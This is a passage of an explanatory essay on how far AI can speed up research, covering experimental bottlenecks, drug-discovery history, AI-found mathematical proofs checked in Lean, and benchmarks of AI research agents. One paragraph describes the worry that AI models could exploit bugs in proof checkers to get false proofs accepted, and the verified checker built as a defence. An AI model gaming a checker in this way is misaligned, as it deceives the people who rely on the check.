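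Forethought replies that economists' estimates of the elasticity vary widely. In its model of AI research with fixed computing power, those estimates imply a maximum speed between 2 and about 100 times today's. Another reply is that the ratio of researchers' labor to computing power in AI has changed enormously without either one halting progress. This is reasonable evidence against a very low elasticity in AI research, but it is little evidence about biology, where the ratio of thinkers to laboratories has not changed by a comparable amount.

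MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century of progress even if medicine supplied none. This may be true, but it gives up the claim that most readers care about. It also doesn't help within a project, where the slowest steps still limit the pace. A drug developer who speeds up the analysis must still wait for a slow trial.

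The most damaging objection is in one of their footnotes, which credits the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose AI researchers first take on all the work they can do in parallel, leaving only tasks that must be done one after another. Each further tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it. A ten-millionfold increase brings the pace at the end of the decade to only 13 times the usual one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that "the case no longer seems clear." If effort grew steadily to that level, the average pace would be about seven times the usual one. The decade would then bring roughly 70 years of progress, or less if ideas become harder to find.

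### Five ways to move a constraint

Both arguments depend on AI reducing the delay from the slow steps. There are five ways to do this: use a faster test, run tests in parallel, learn more from each test, build more capacity, or change the rules.

A faster test helps only if its result reliably predicts that of the slow one. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli*, the bacterium in which biologists copy DNA, with a salt-marsh species that doubles every 9.4 minutes instead of about every 20. The swap could save a day or two from a procedure that takes up to a week, and it is fairly safe because the bacteria only have to copy DNA. A stand-in for a patient is much harder to trust. Researchers have to compare the fast test with the slow one, so they must wait for the slow result at least once. Amodei sees this problem in research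 on aging, a process that takes decades. He thinks the field may need reliable markers of aging more than anything else, and admits that scientists could double the human lifespan without being able to know it within 5 to 10 years.

Researchers can run tests in parallel when no test depends on another's result. This is plausible when they are searching through many unrelated tools or drug candidates, but much less so when they are refining a single treatment after each experiment. They also need enough animals, instruments and staff to run the tests at the same time.

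AI can learn more from each experiment only if today's experiments leave a lot of information unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best ones and analyzing their results. But the data may not contain the important fact. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse, on a failing project in his laboratory. His team took six months to find that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques thinks people will remain involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

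Building more capacity requires somebody to pay for it and the scarce thing to be something people can copy. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. They multiply rough factors of two for more productive workers, three for better-run organizations and two for more people doing manual work. They call their work a rough research note and are not very confident in the result. Robots could add more. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest that abundant AI could cut this to around a year. But costs do not always keep falling. According to McCarty, the price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but it has been flat or rising since 2020.

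Changing a rule helps when that rule causes the delay and the people who control it agree to the change. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a requirement to give 15 days' notice of such meetings may have been one reason for the delay. The agency could shorten the notice period without any new science, but changing a rule could not shorten the time a vaccine takes to protect someone.

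### What a shorter wait is worth

The 36-month project from Hebenstreit and colleagues shows how much these routes could matter. The rows of the table differ only in waiting time. In all of them, AI speeds up the 24 months of cognitive work by a factor of 100 and, where possible, the laboratory work by a factor of 25.

| Fixed waiting time | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 laboratory months are fixed | 12.2 months | 2.9x |
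| 6 of the 12 are fixed | 6.5 months | 5.6x |
| 3 of the 12 are fixed | 3.6 months | 10x |
| A one-month test replaces the 3-month wait | 1.6 months | 22.5x |
| Nobody needs the 3-month test at all | 0.6 months | 60x |

The same AI produces anything from a useful improvement to a transformation, depending on how long testing takes. If a test takes three months, making the AI even smarter would save less than three weeks, while shortening the test to one month would save two months.

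Several modest changes can also combine to produce a large speed-up. Suppose the 12 fixed months consist of six rounds of experiments, each with a two-month wait. Halving the wait with a better test would cut the project to 6.2 months, and so would halving the number of rounds by choosing better experiments. Doing both would cut it to 3.2 months, 11 times faster than the original. This is probably the best version of the optimists' case, because it does not depend on any single limit disappearing.

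It does leave out the time needed to develop the better test. If researchers needed two years to find a one-month substitute and show that it worked, the first project to use it would gain nothing, but later projects would each save the full two months. A faster test is therefore most valuable where many projects face the same wait, as when every laboratory in a field uses the same mouse model.

### What reasoning cannot supply

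Some readers thought Amodei had been too cautious. One commenter on the forum LessWrong could not see how anyone could be confident that AI would be unable to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he described, since it would put more intellectual work into them than civilization has ever put into any topic. Another argued that humanlike robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster.

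The first commenter is right that skeptics can rarely prove that a limit has no way around it. But the lack of proof does not show that a way exists, or that anyone will find it within ten years. A project may also face several limits, all of which must be loosened. If a treatment required loosening five limits, and AI had an independent 80 percent chance of loosening each one in time, the chance of loosening all five would be only 33 percent. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect most limits to be loosened in time and still expect most treatments to be late.

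DeBardeleben starts from a premise as generous as Amodei's, that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work on a computer. He argues that the shortage would then shift from reasoning to choosing worthwhile questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing which claims the evidence supports, and having an accountable institution decide what to do about them. He calls this shift the scarcity inversion.

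Choosing questions looks like the easiest of these for AI to take over, since it is mostly reasoning, though DeBardeleben describes two problems. He cites a system that combined scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, it was still finding new connections, but its new concepts took it no further from where it had started. He suggests that at some point an experiment would be worth more than another round of thinking. He also warns that every project in a program can look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistake. Better AI may well reduce both problems, so this scarcity is the least likely to last.

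His point about unmade measurements and institutional authority is harder to answer, though the part about measurements needs qualifying. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures, almost none of which had been measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine as many structures as AlphaFold did in one year. AlphaFold could predict them because biologists had already measured many others, and its predictions still omit details that matter for drugs. Reasoning can sometimes replace a missing measurement, but only where enough similar measurements exist to learn from and to check the answer against. McCarty notes that biologists still cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene placed in *E. coli* will produce a working protein.

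An AI cannot grant itself authority, but institutions can delegate some of it. DeBardeleben himself would let AI agents run low-risk experiments on their own, with a separate review deciding which results count as evidence. He expects the boundary to move as institutions learn how far to trust these systems. Authority is therefore a constraint that only people can loosen, and they will want a record of results first, which also takes time to gather.

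The argument's unproved step is that abundant thinking will shorten the waits. Amodei shows that good ideas have sometimes been scarce in biology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse show that the supply of AI research effort could grow enormously. Neither source shows how long AI would take to find a substitute for a slow experiment, demonstrate that the substitute gives the right answers, and persuade a regulator or a skeptical colleague to accept it. Amodei says the key question is how fast intelligence gets around the other limits, and in what order, but his answer for biology is an informed guess.

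## Earlier technologies that sped up one stage of research

Between 1950 and 2010, several drug-research tools became hundreds or thousands of times more productive, while the cost of developing a new drug rose about a hundredfold. This is probably the best historical evidence that speeding up individual stages of research doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process. But some long-standing delays have been overcome, and those cases suggest what AI would have to change.

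### Cheaper research, costlier drugs

In the 1980s and 1990s chemists developed combinatorial chemistry, a way to make large families of related compounds from a common set of building blocks. It let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year, according to figures quoted in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016). High-throughput screening, which tests large collections of compounds against a protein, cut the cost of these tests tenfold from the mid-1990s.

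DNA sequencing improved even more. The cost of reading a human genome fell about 180,000-fold, from over $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. The figures come from NHGRI, the US genome research institute, which counts labor, chemicals and machines but leaves out the cost of interpreting the results. The omission matters because, as McCarty observes, biologists have become much better at reading DNA than at understanding it.

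Meanwhile, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years. Over 60 years, that is a hundredfold fall. In 2012, the investment analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues named the trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power.

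Drug approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010. The number of approvals had been 20 to 30 a year and has since roughly doubled, according to Scannell's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives an average of about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025. But Scannell says in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that approvals per dollar have only stayed flat, so spending must have roughly doubled too. Many of the newer drugs also treat few people, and half of those approved in 2025 were for rare diseases. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, found no sustained recovery, largely because so many drugs still fail late in testing.

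The new tools may still have helped, since drugs per dollar might have fallen even further without them. A new drug has to compete with every good old one, and cheap generic versions now fill over 90 percent of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Regulators have also demanded more evidence since the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, and companies got used to responding to problems by spending more. Eroom's law therefore shows only that other factors outweighed the enormous gains in the early stages.

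### Why a better test can beat a hundred times more candidates

Scannell and Bosley add another explanation, which bears more directly on AI. Before trying a compound in people, researchers try it in cells and animals that stand in for patients. The predictive validity of such a test is how closely its ranking of compounds matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is worthless and 1 means it is perfect.

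A small version of their model shows why this matters so much. Give each candidate one score in the laboratory and another in patients, and let both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work in patients, which means a patient score of at least 2.33. For a candidate with laboratory score y,

chance of working = 1 − Φ((2.33 − correlation × y) ÷ √(1 − correlation²))

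where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Only one candidate in 1,000 reaches a laboratory score of 3.09, one in 10,000 reaches 3.72, and one in 100,000 reaches 4.26. A company that screens 1,000 candidates can expect its best one to score roughly 3.09 or a little more, and similarly for larger numbers. The table gives the chance that a candidate with each of these scores works in patients.

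| Correlation between test and patients | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 65% | 82% |

At a correlation of 0.4, screening 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the chance of success from 12 to 18 percent. Raising the correlation to 0.5 while still screening 1,000 has the same effect. At a correlation of 0.2, an increase of 0.1 helps as much as screening 100 times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to distinguish from experimental noise.

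The same arithmetic can produce a decline. If a company went from 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.4 to 100,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.2, its chance of success would fall from 12 to 7 percent. Scannell and Bosley think something similar happened to the whole industry. Good tests, such as infecting animals with bacteria to try out antibiotics, led to good drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory tests are poor. In the model, worsening tests could account for a decline this large, but nobody can properly check whether they did, because measuring the correlation would mean giving people large numbers of compounds that had failed in the laboratory.

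In the bottom row, where the correlation is 0.7, a hundredfold increase in screening doubles the chance of success, from 41 to 82 percent. Cheap screening is therefore very valuable once the test is good. Until then, a slow but informative experiment may be more useful. Scannell recalls that the chemists who developed a class of stomach-acid drugs in the early 1970s tried some of their compounds in live animals, where they could observe the effect on acid, how the drug behaved in the body and its side effects all at once. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds.

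### A vaccine in under a year

Developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to *COVID-19* (2020) by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. In January 2020, two days after Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a vaccine. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. By the end of the year, regulators had given at least ten vaccines some form of authorization.

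Developers saved much of the time by starting steps before earlier ones had finished. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies, though development otherwise followed traditional practices. Governments and companies also paid for phase 3 trials and full-size factories before they could be confident that the vaccines worked, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*. The industry calls this working "at risk". Pfizer did the same with its Covid pill and had a commercial manufacturing process in 17 months. Going from a few grams in the laboratory to a commercial plant normally takes two to three years by itself, partly because companies wait for clinical results to justify the next expense, as *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months* explains.

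Testing the vaccine still involved waiting. Pfizer's large trial began in July 2020. Volunteers took two doses 21 days apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least seven days after the second, so no illness could count until four weeks after a volunteer's first dose. The company then had to wait for volunteers to catch Covid. In the main analysis, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. That is roughly one in 110 of the placebo group. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or a much longer wait. Researchers also followed volunteers for a median of two months to check for side effects.

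The usual comparison of ten years with one makes the COVID-19 vaccines look slightly more impressive than they were. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* points out that earlier work on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had already identified the spike protein as the part of the virus to aim at. Developers therefore began with a good target, which companies working on Alzheimer's lack. They also had enormous public funding, and the disease was spreading fast enough for trials to produce results quickly.

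### Protein structures after AlphaFold

To learn a protein's shape, researchers used to have to measure it, often by growing the protein into a crystal and scattering x-rays off it. AlphaFold predicts shapes well enough for many purposes, so biologists largely no longer have to measure ordinary proteins. Codon's *AI for Science* reported in January 2023 that many of its predicted structures closely resemble measured ones.

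Drug developers gained less. Codon added that using the predicted structures to model how a protein interacts with other molecules, such as antibiotics, worked no better than chance. Later versions of AlphaFold predict such interactions, but they don't solve the problem Koller described of knowing which protein to target.

Even before AlphaFold, the labor needed to work out a protein's structure from x-ray data had fallen at least a thousandfold over 50 years, by Scannell and Bosley's figures. Yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell during most of that time. AlphaFold gave structural biologists the structures that are their final product. It made one input easier for drug developers to get, but a shortage of structures had not been their main problem.

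### What made the difference

Vaccine developers and AlphaFold's users benefited because the step that was holding them up became faster and they could still trust the results. The vaccines went through large human trials, and AlphaFold's makers could compare its predictions with structures that others had measured. Screening and sequencing gave drug companies many more possibilities to pursue, but at first did little to help them identify which would work in people.

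It is easy to find a rule that fits four cases after the fact, so this one needs to be tested on a new case. If the rule is right, cheap sequencing should raise the output of drugs wherever it improves the choice of target. Human genetics allows a test because some people are born with variants that make a protein more or less active, and researchers can look to their health for a hint of what a drug acting on that protein might do.

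*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimated that drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that genetic support more than doubled the rate of approval when the responsible gene was clear. For inherited single-gene conditions, genetic evidence also predicted later successes. Scannell attributes the uptick in approvals since 2010 to genetics too, especially in rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which any single gene usually plays a smaller part.

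*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that most of this evidence is retrospective. Companies had often started the successful projects for reasons other than genetics, so it is unclear how much choosing targets based on genetic evidence would improve the odds.

Even if the factor of 2.6 is accurate, the gain is well short of tenfold. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60 percent of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support. If the two figures use comparable definitions, about 37 percent of the drugs entering trials had such support. If every drug entering trials had it, the same number of trials would produce only about 1.6 times as many approvals.

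### When one tool can do many jobs

Optimists can object that all these precedents are too narrow. A sequencing machine can only sequence, so it can't help when the bottleneck moves to another stage of research. AI can read, design, analyze and plan, and it might also work out which laboratory tests are reliable.

Between 1950 and 2010, drug researchers gained better chemistry, faster screening, cheaper ways to sequence DNA and determine protein structures, computer-aided design and genetically modified mice. Together these sped up a large part of early research, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell. Speeding up many tasks is evidently not enough if the test used to choose between drug candidates stays poor. Scannell warns that giving AI data from bad biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second."

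But none of those tools could reason about the test itself. Scannell and Bosley suspect that a lot of useful information about which laboratory models predict human results never reaches the people who choose between projects. They wanted someone to collect it and to compare the models systematically across diseases that already have drugs. This work is slow and rarely advances an academic's career, and AI could do much of it. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start from human data and use AI to get more out of it. The history of screening gives no reason to think this approach will fail.

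Companies may have too little financial incentive to develop better laboratory models of cancer. A company that pays for a better model reveals its drug target when it publishes its first results in patients, and rivals can then pursue the same target without paying for the model. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and according to Scannell nearly everyone involved believed the laboratory models behind them were inadequate. AI could make better models cheaper to build, but companies would still struggle to keep rivals from benefiting.

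Scannell also repeats David Shaywitz's comparison of AI in drug research to electricity in American factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, which improved productivity only slightly. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt the factories around power delivered to each workstation. The comparison is another reason not to judge AI's eventual effect by its early results. It is also a reason to doubt that the effect will come within a decade, though a weaker one, because AI might help redesign drug research in a way that an electric motor could not help redesign a factory.

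## Mathematics and computing, where results can be checked by machine

In mathematics, the problem, the attempted solutions and the final check can all be on a computer. This makes the field the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how AI affects research that has no physical steps. The experiment is imperfect, since AI companies have worked unusually hard on mathematics, partly because its answers are easy to check, and they choose which successes to announce.

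### The record of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is that the important zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of prime numbers all lie on a single line. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least five twelfths of them. Claude raised the share to two thirds in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. In October, OpenAI published a proof that none of the zeros lies beyond a certain distance from the line, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. The table shows how long each stage took; the dates of the search come from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

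| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude search for a proof | October 6 to November 16 | 6 weeks |
| They release the complete proof in Lean | November 20 | 4 days |
| The Lean community certifies it | November 21 | 1 day |
| Anthropic staff and Claude cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 | November 25 | 4 days |
| Mathematicians fully understand it | Not yet | Unknown |

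On December 2 Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a flat piece of the space that the rule maps into itself. For example, a rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on one has an invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed a well-behaved operator that has only those two.

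The proof is five pages long, or 3,640 lines in Lean. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) traces it to work by OpenAI's AI on a weaker problem, which OpenAI had posted as a manuscript on September 27. Anthropic's Claude read the manuscript on November 5 and had a proof by November 14.

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on October 6, in 372 families of related results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, about one problem in eleven led to a published result. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium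 service. Nearly all came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A month earlier, the company's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow had required a large group of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing.

Records for the degree–diameter problem show that the change has spread to narrower fields. The problem asks how many points a network can have if each point has a limited number of links and every point can be reached from every other within a set number of steps. With three links per point and two steps, the answer is 10, because a point has three neighbors and each neighbor leads to at most two more points. For most larger cases nobody knows the answer, so researchers keep a table of the largest networks found for 126 combinations of links and steps.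 A computer can check a new entry by counting its links and steps.

Between January 1 and October 7, 2026, researchers replaced records in this table 192 times, in 80 of the 126 cells, according to DeBardeleben. So 112 of the replacements beat a record set earlier that year. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but DeBardeleben cautions that older updates are incompletely recorded and that the timing does not prove AI was the cause. Finding a larger network is also a much smaller achievement than proving a famous conjecture.

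### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant such as Lean requires each step of a proof to be small enough for a program to check. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice some whole number, the author starts with 2m and 2n and has to supply a whole number whose double is their sum. The author supplies m + n and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then confirms that the rule is already proved, that it applies to these numbers, and that the result has exactly the form the claim requires.

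Confirming m + n takes no insight, even though thinking of it takes a little, so it doesn't matter whether the step came from a professor, an AI or a lucky guess. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. A long proof repeats the process millions of times, and later steps can cite each result already proved.

This doesn't quite make "checked in Lean" a guarantee. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, sets out four questions to ask about an AI-written proof:

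1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, rather than a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid according to checkers that people can trust?

The first is the easiest to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. The post gives a version in two lines of code that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. Lean would reject any proof of it. But a misstatement can also be true and easy to prove, and Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

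For the Riemann proof, specialists had answered the first question in advance. The formal statement was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put it there. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people then compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the exported proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three.

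During the summer, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, therefore supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that the checker's method could not accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to.

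### What became scarce next

Once proofs became easy to produce, formalization was the first bottleneck. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, and in around 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. The danger of skipping formalization became clear within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error in one had undermined the other two, and revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three had been formalized.

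AI has already eased this shortage a good deal. Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a project on verified software, AI models translated 97 percent of 1,276 formal statements from one proof language to another and proved the translations correct. The team estimated that the proofs alone would have taken people two and a half years of work.

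However, people still have to read the definitions. Another company, Axiom, has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To know whether it states the right theorem, a person must understand about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Review is harder to speed up. At three hours each, the 722 manuscripts took about 2,200 hours of AI thinking. A reviewer typically spends six hours on one round, so reading them all once would take about 4,300 hours, and a difficult proof can take far longer. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 papers in his specialty and found seven relevant, only one of which was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable,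 but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A mathematician at New York University called some of the writing "AI slop" and would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him.

AI can also help check proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a rival proof by another mathematician, reportedly done without AI, became public. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, several people soon used AI to identify potential problems in the rival proof. When a proof is formal, reviewers don't have to check each step, but they must still judge whether the result is interesting and whether the paper credits earlier work.

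Understanding has lagged furthest behind. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, accepts that the Riemann hypothesis has been solved. "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet," he told the Associated Press for *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Alpöge has not mastered all the mathematics either. By November 22, Rubinstein had written 265 pages of explanation with the help of three AI systems, but the draft still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses for the central inequality. Others have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, mostly with AI, and no person has fully reviewed them, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

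It is unclear whether this lack of understanding slows discovery. On November 29, nine days after the original proof appeared, Axiom announced an extension of the method to further functions, though the extension relies on three results that its Lean code assumes without proof. AI can apparently build on a proof before people have understood it. If the goal is to prove more theorems, human understanding may not be a bottleneck. Many mathematicians would say that the goal is understanding, and by that measure the field's output has grown much less than its list of theorems.

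Choosing which problems to work on may be the last bottleneck. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Alex Davies, who works on mathematics at the company, says he can imagine machines making the discoveries while people understand them and decide what to pursue next. But several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generated some of the questions in the company's collection itself, because they are so specialized or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would show much more about where AI still falls short.

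### What carries over to laboratory science

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can contribute to deep discoveries. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied ideas beyond his expertise. The invariant subspace proof needed even less human direction, as far as the published account shows. People who doubt that AI will speed up medicine can no longer argue that it only rearranges what people already know.

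It is unclear how much of this speed would carry over to a laboratory. The mathematical work was fast partly because nobody had to wait for experiments. When each result takes days, even a long chain of results that depend on one another can be finished quickly. None of this work required a new measurement, so it provides no evidence about how to shorten an experiment that takes three months.

The other advantage was an almost perfect test. In the terms that Scannell and Bosley use for drug discovery, a proof checker has a predictive validity close to 1, so generating more candidates helps a great deal. To benefit as mathematics has, another field would need a test that is both fast and trustworthy. Mathematicians built theirs before they needed it. The Lean community could certify the Riemann proof in a day because people had spent years writing and vetting the library behind it.

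In one case in biology, AI has already found the right idea quickly. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google DeepMind, without giving it his unpublished answer. Two days later it offered five explanations, with his at the top. The company says the hint would have saved his team years. But Penadés knew the first explanation was right only because his team had already done the experiments. Another laboratory given the same list would still have had to test the explanations.

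## Controlled tests of AI systems doing research

A famous proof shows what AI systems can do but not how often they fail. In a controlled test, researchers set the task in advance and count failures as well as successes. Such tests also help separate three abilities that a scientist uses in a single project: solving an already stated problem, choosing the next experiment, and finding a new direction. In the tests of 2026, AI was best at solving stated problems and worst at finding new directions.

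### Solving a stated problem

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Many of the problems adapt a recent paper. For example, physicists had done a calculation in five dimensions about an object similar to a black hole, and one problem is to do it in four. A solver has to find the original paper, change its equations and write a program to solve them. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to solve this problem.

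OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Astra missed only one problem, which was to find the equation behind a given curve. None of the agents solved it. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists then found mistakes in their own solutions.

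No physicist took the test under the same conditions. Instead, the agents are compared with the specialists' answers and with an estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each agent went through the problems only once, so its score might change a little on a second attempt.

A more important weakness, for judging research as a whole, is that every problem had a single checkable answer and usually a known method. Physicists tend to reach such a calculation late in a project, after they have built a theory, asked a question about it and turned the question into something they can compute. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and they dwell on details that physicists find dull when asked to suggest new problems. The researchers admit that they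 can't quantify these impressions.

### Choosing the next experiment

A project needs fewer rounds of experiments if each experiment is well chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The AI under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the result. The first AI then proposes another experiment. Because the second AI does all the programming, the first AI's programming skill doesn't affect its score.

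Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU, within five days. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts followed the same rules and had the same coding AI, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

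Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, which is like matching in about 17 hours a final result that took them 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123.

The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were few tasks and an AI's efficiency often varied enormously between them. The tasks also suited AI, since scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes and a bad choice wasted little time. AI was also less careful than people to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

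TasteVal doesn't show that the same advantage would hold for experiments on mice, since a biologist can't find out within minutes that an experiment was a poor choice. If it did hold, 12 months of experiments done one after another would take about five.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found less evidence of good judgment. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them before seeing any results. Another AI then tried to run all 415, and three AI auditors judged the outcomes. They considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiments the models had written down first.

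The main weakness is that AI auditors decided which experiments were valuable. But the two findings are compatible. Kanke's models had to rank everything in advance, whereas an AI in TasteVal saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it could do well by learning quickly from mediocre first choices.

### Finding a new direction

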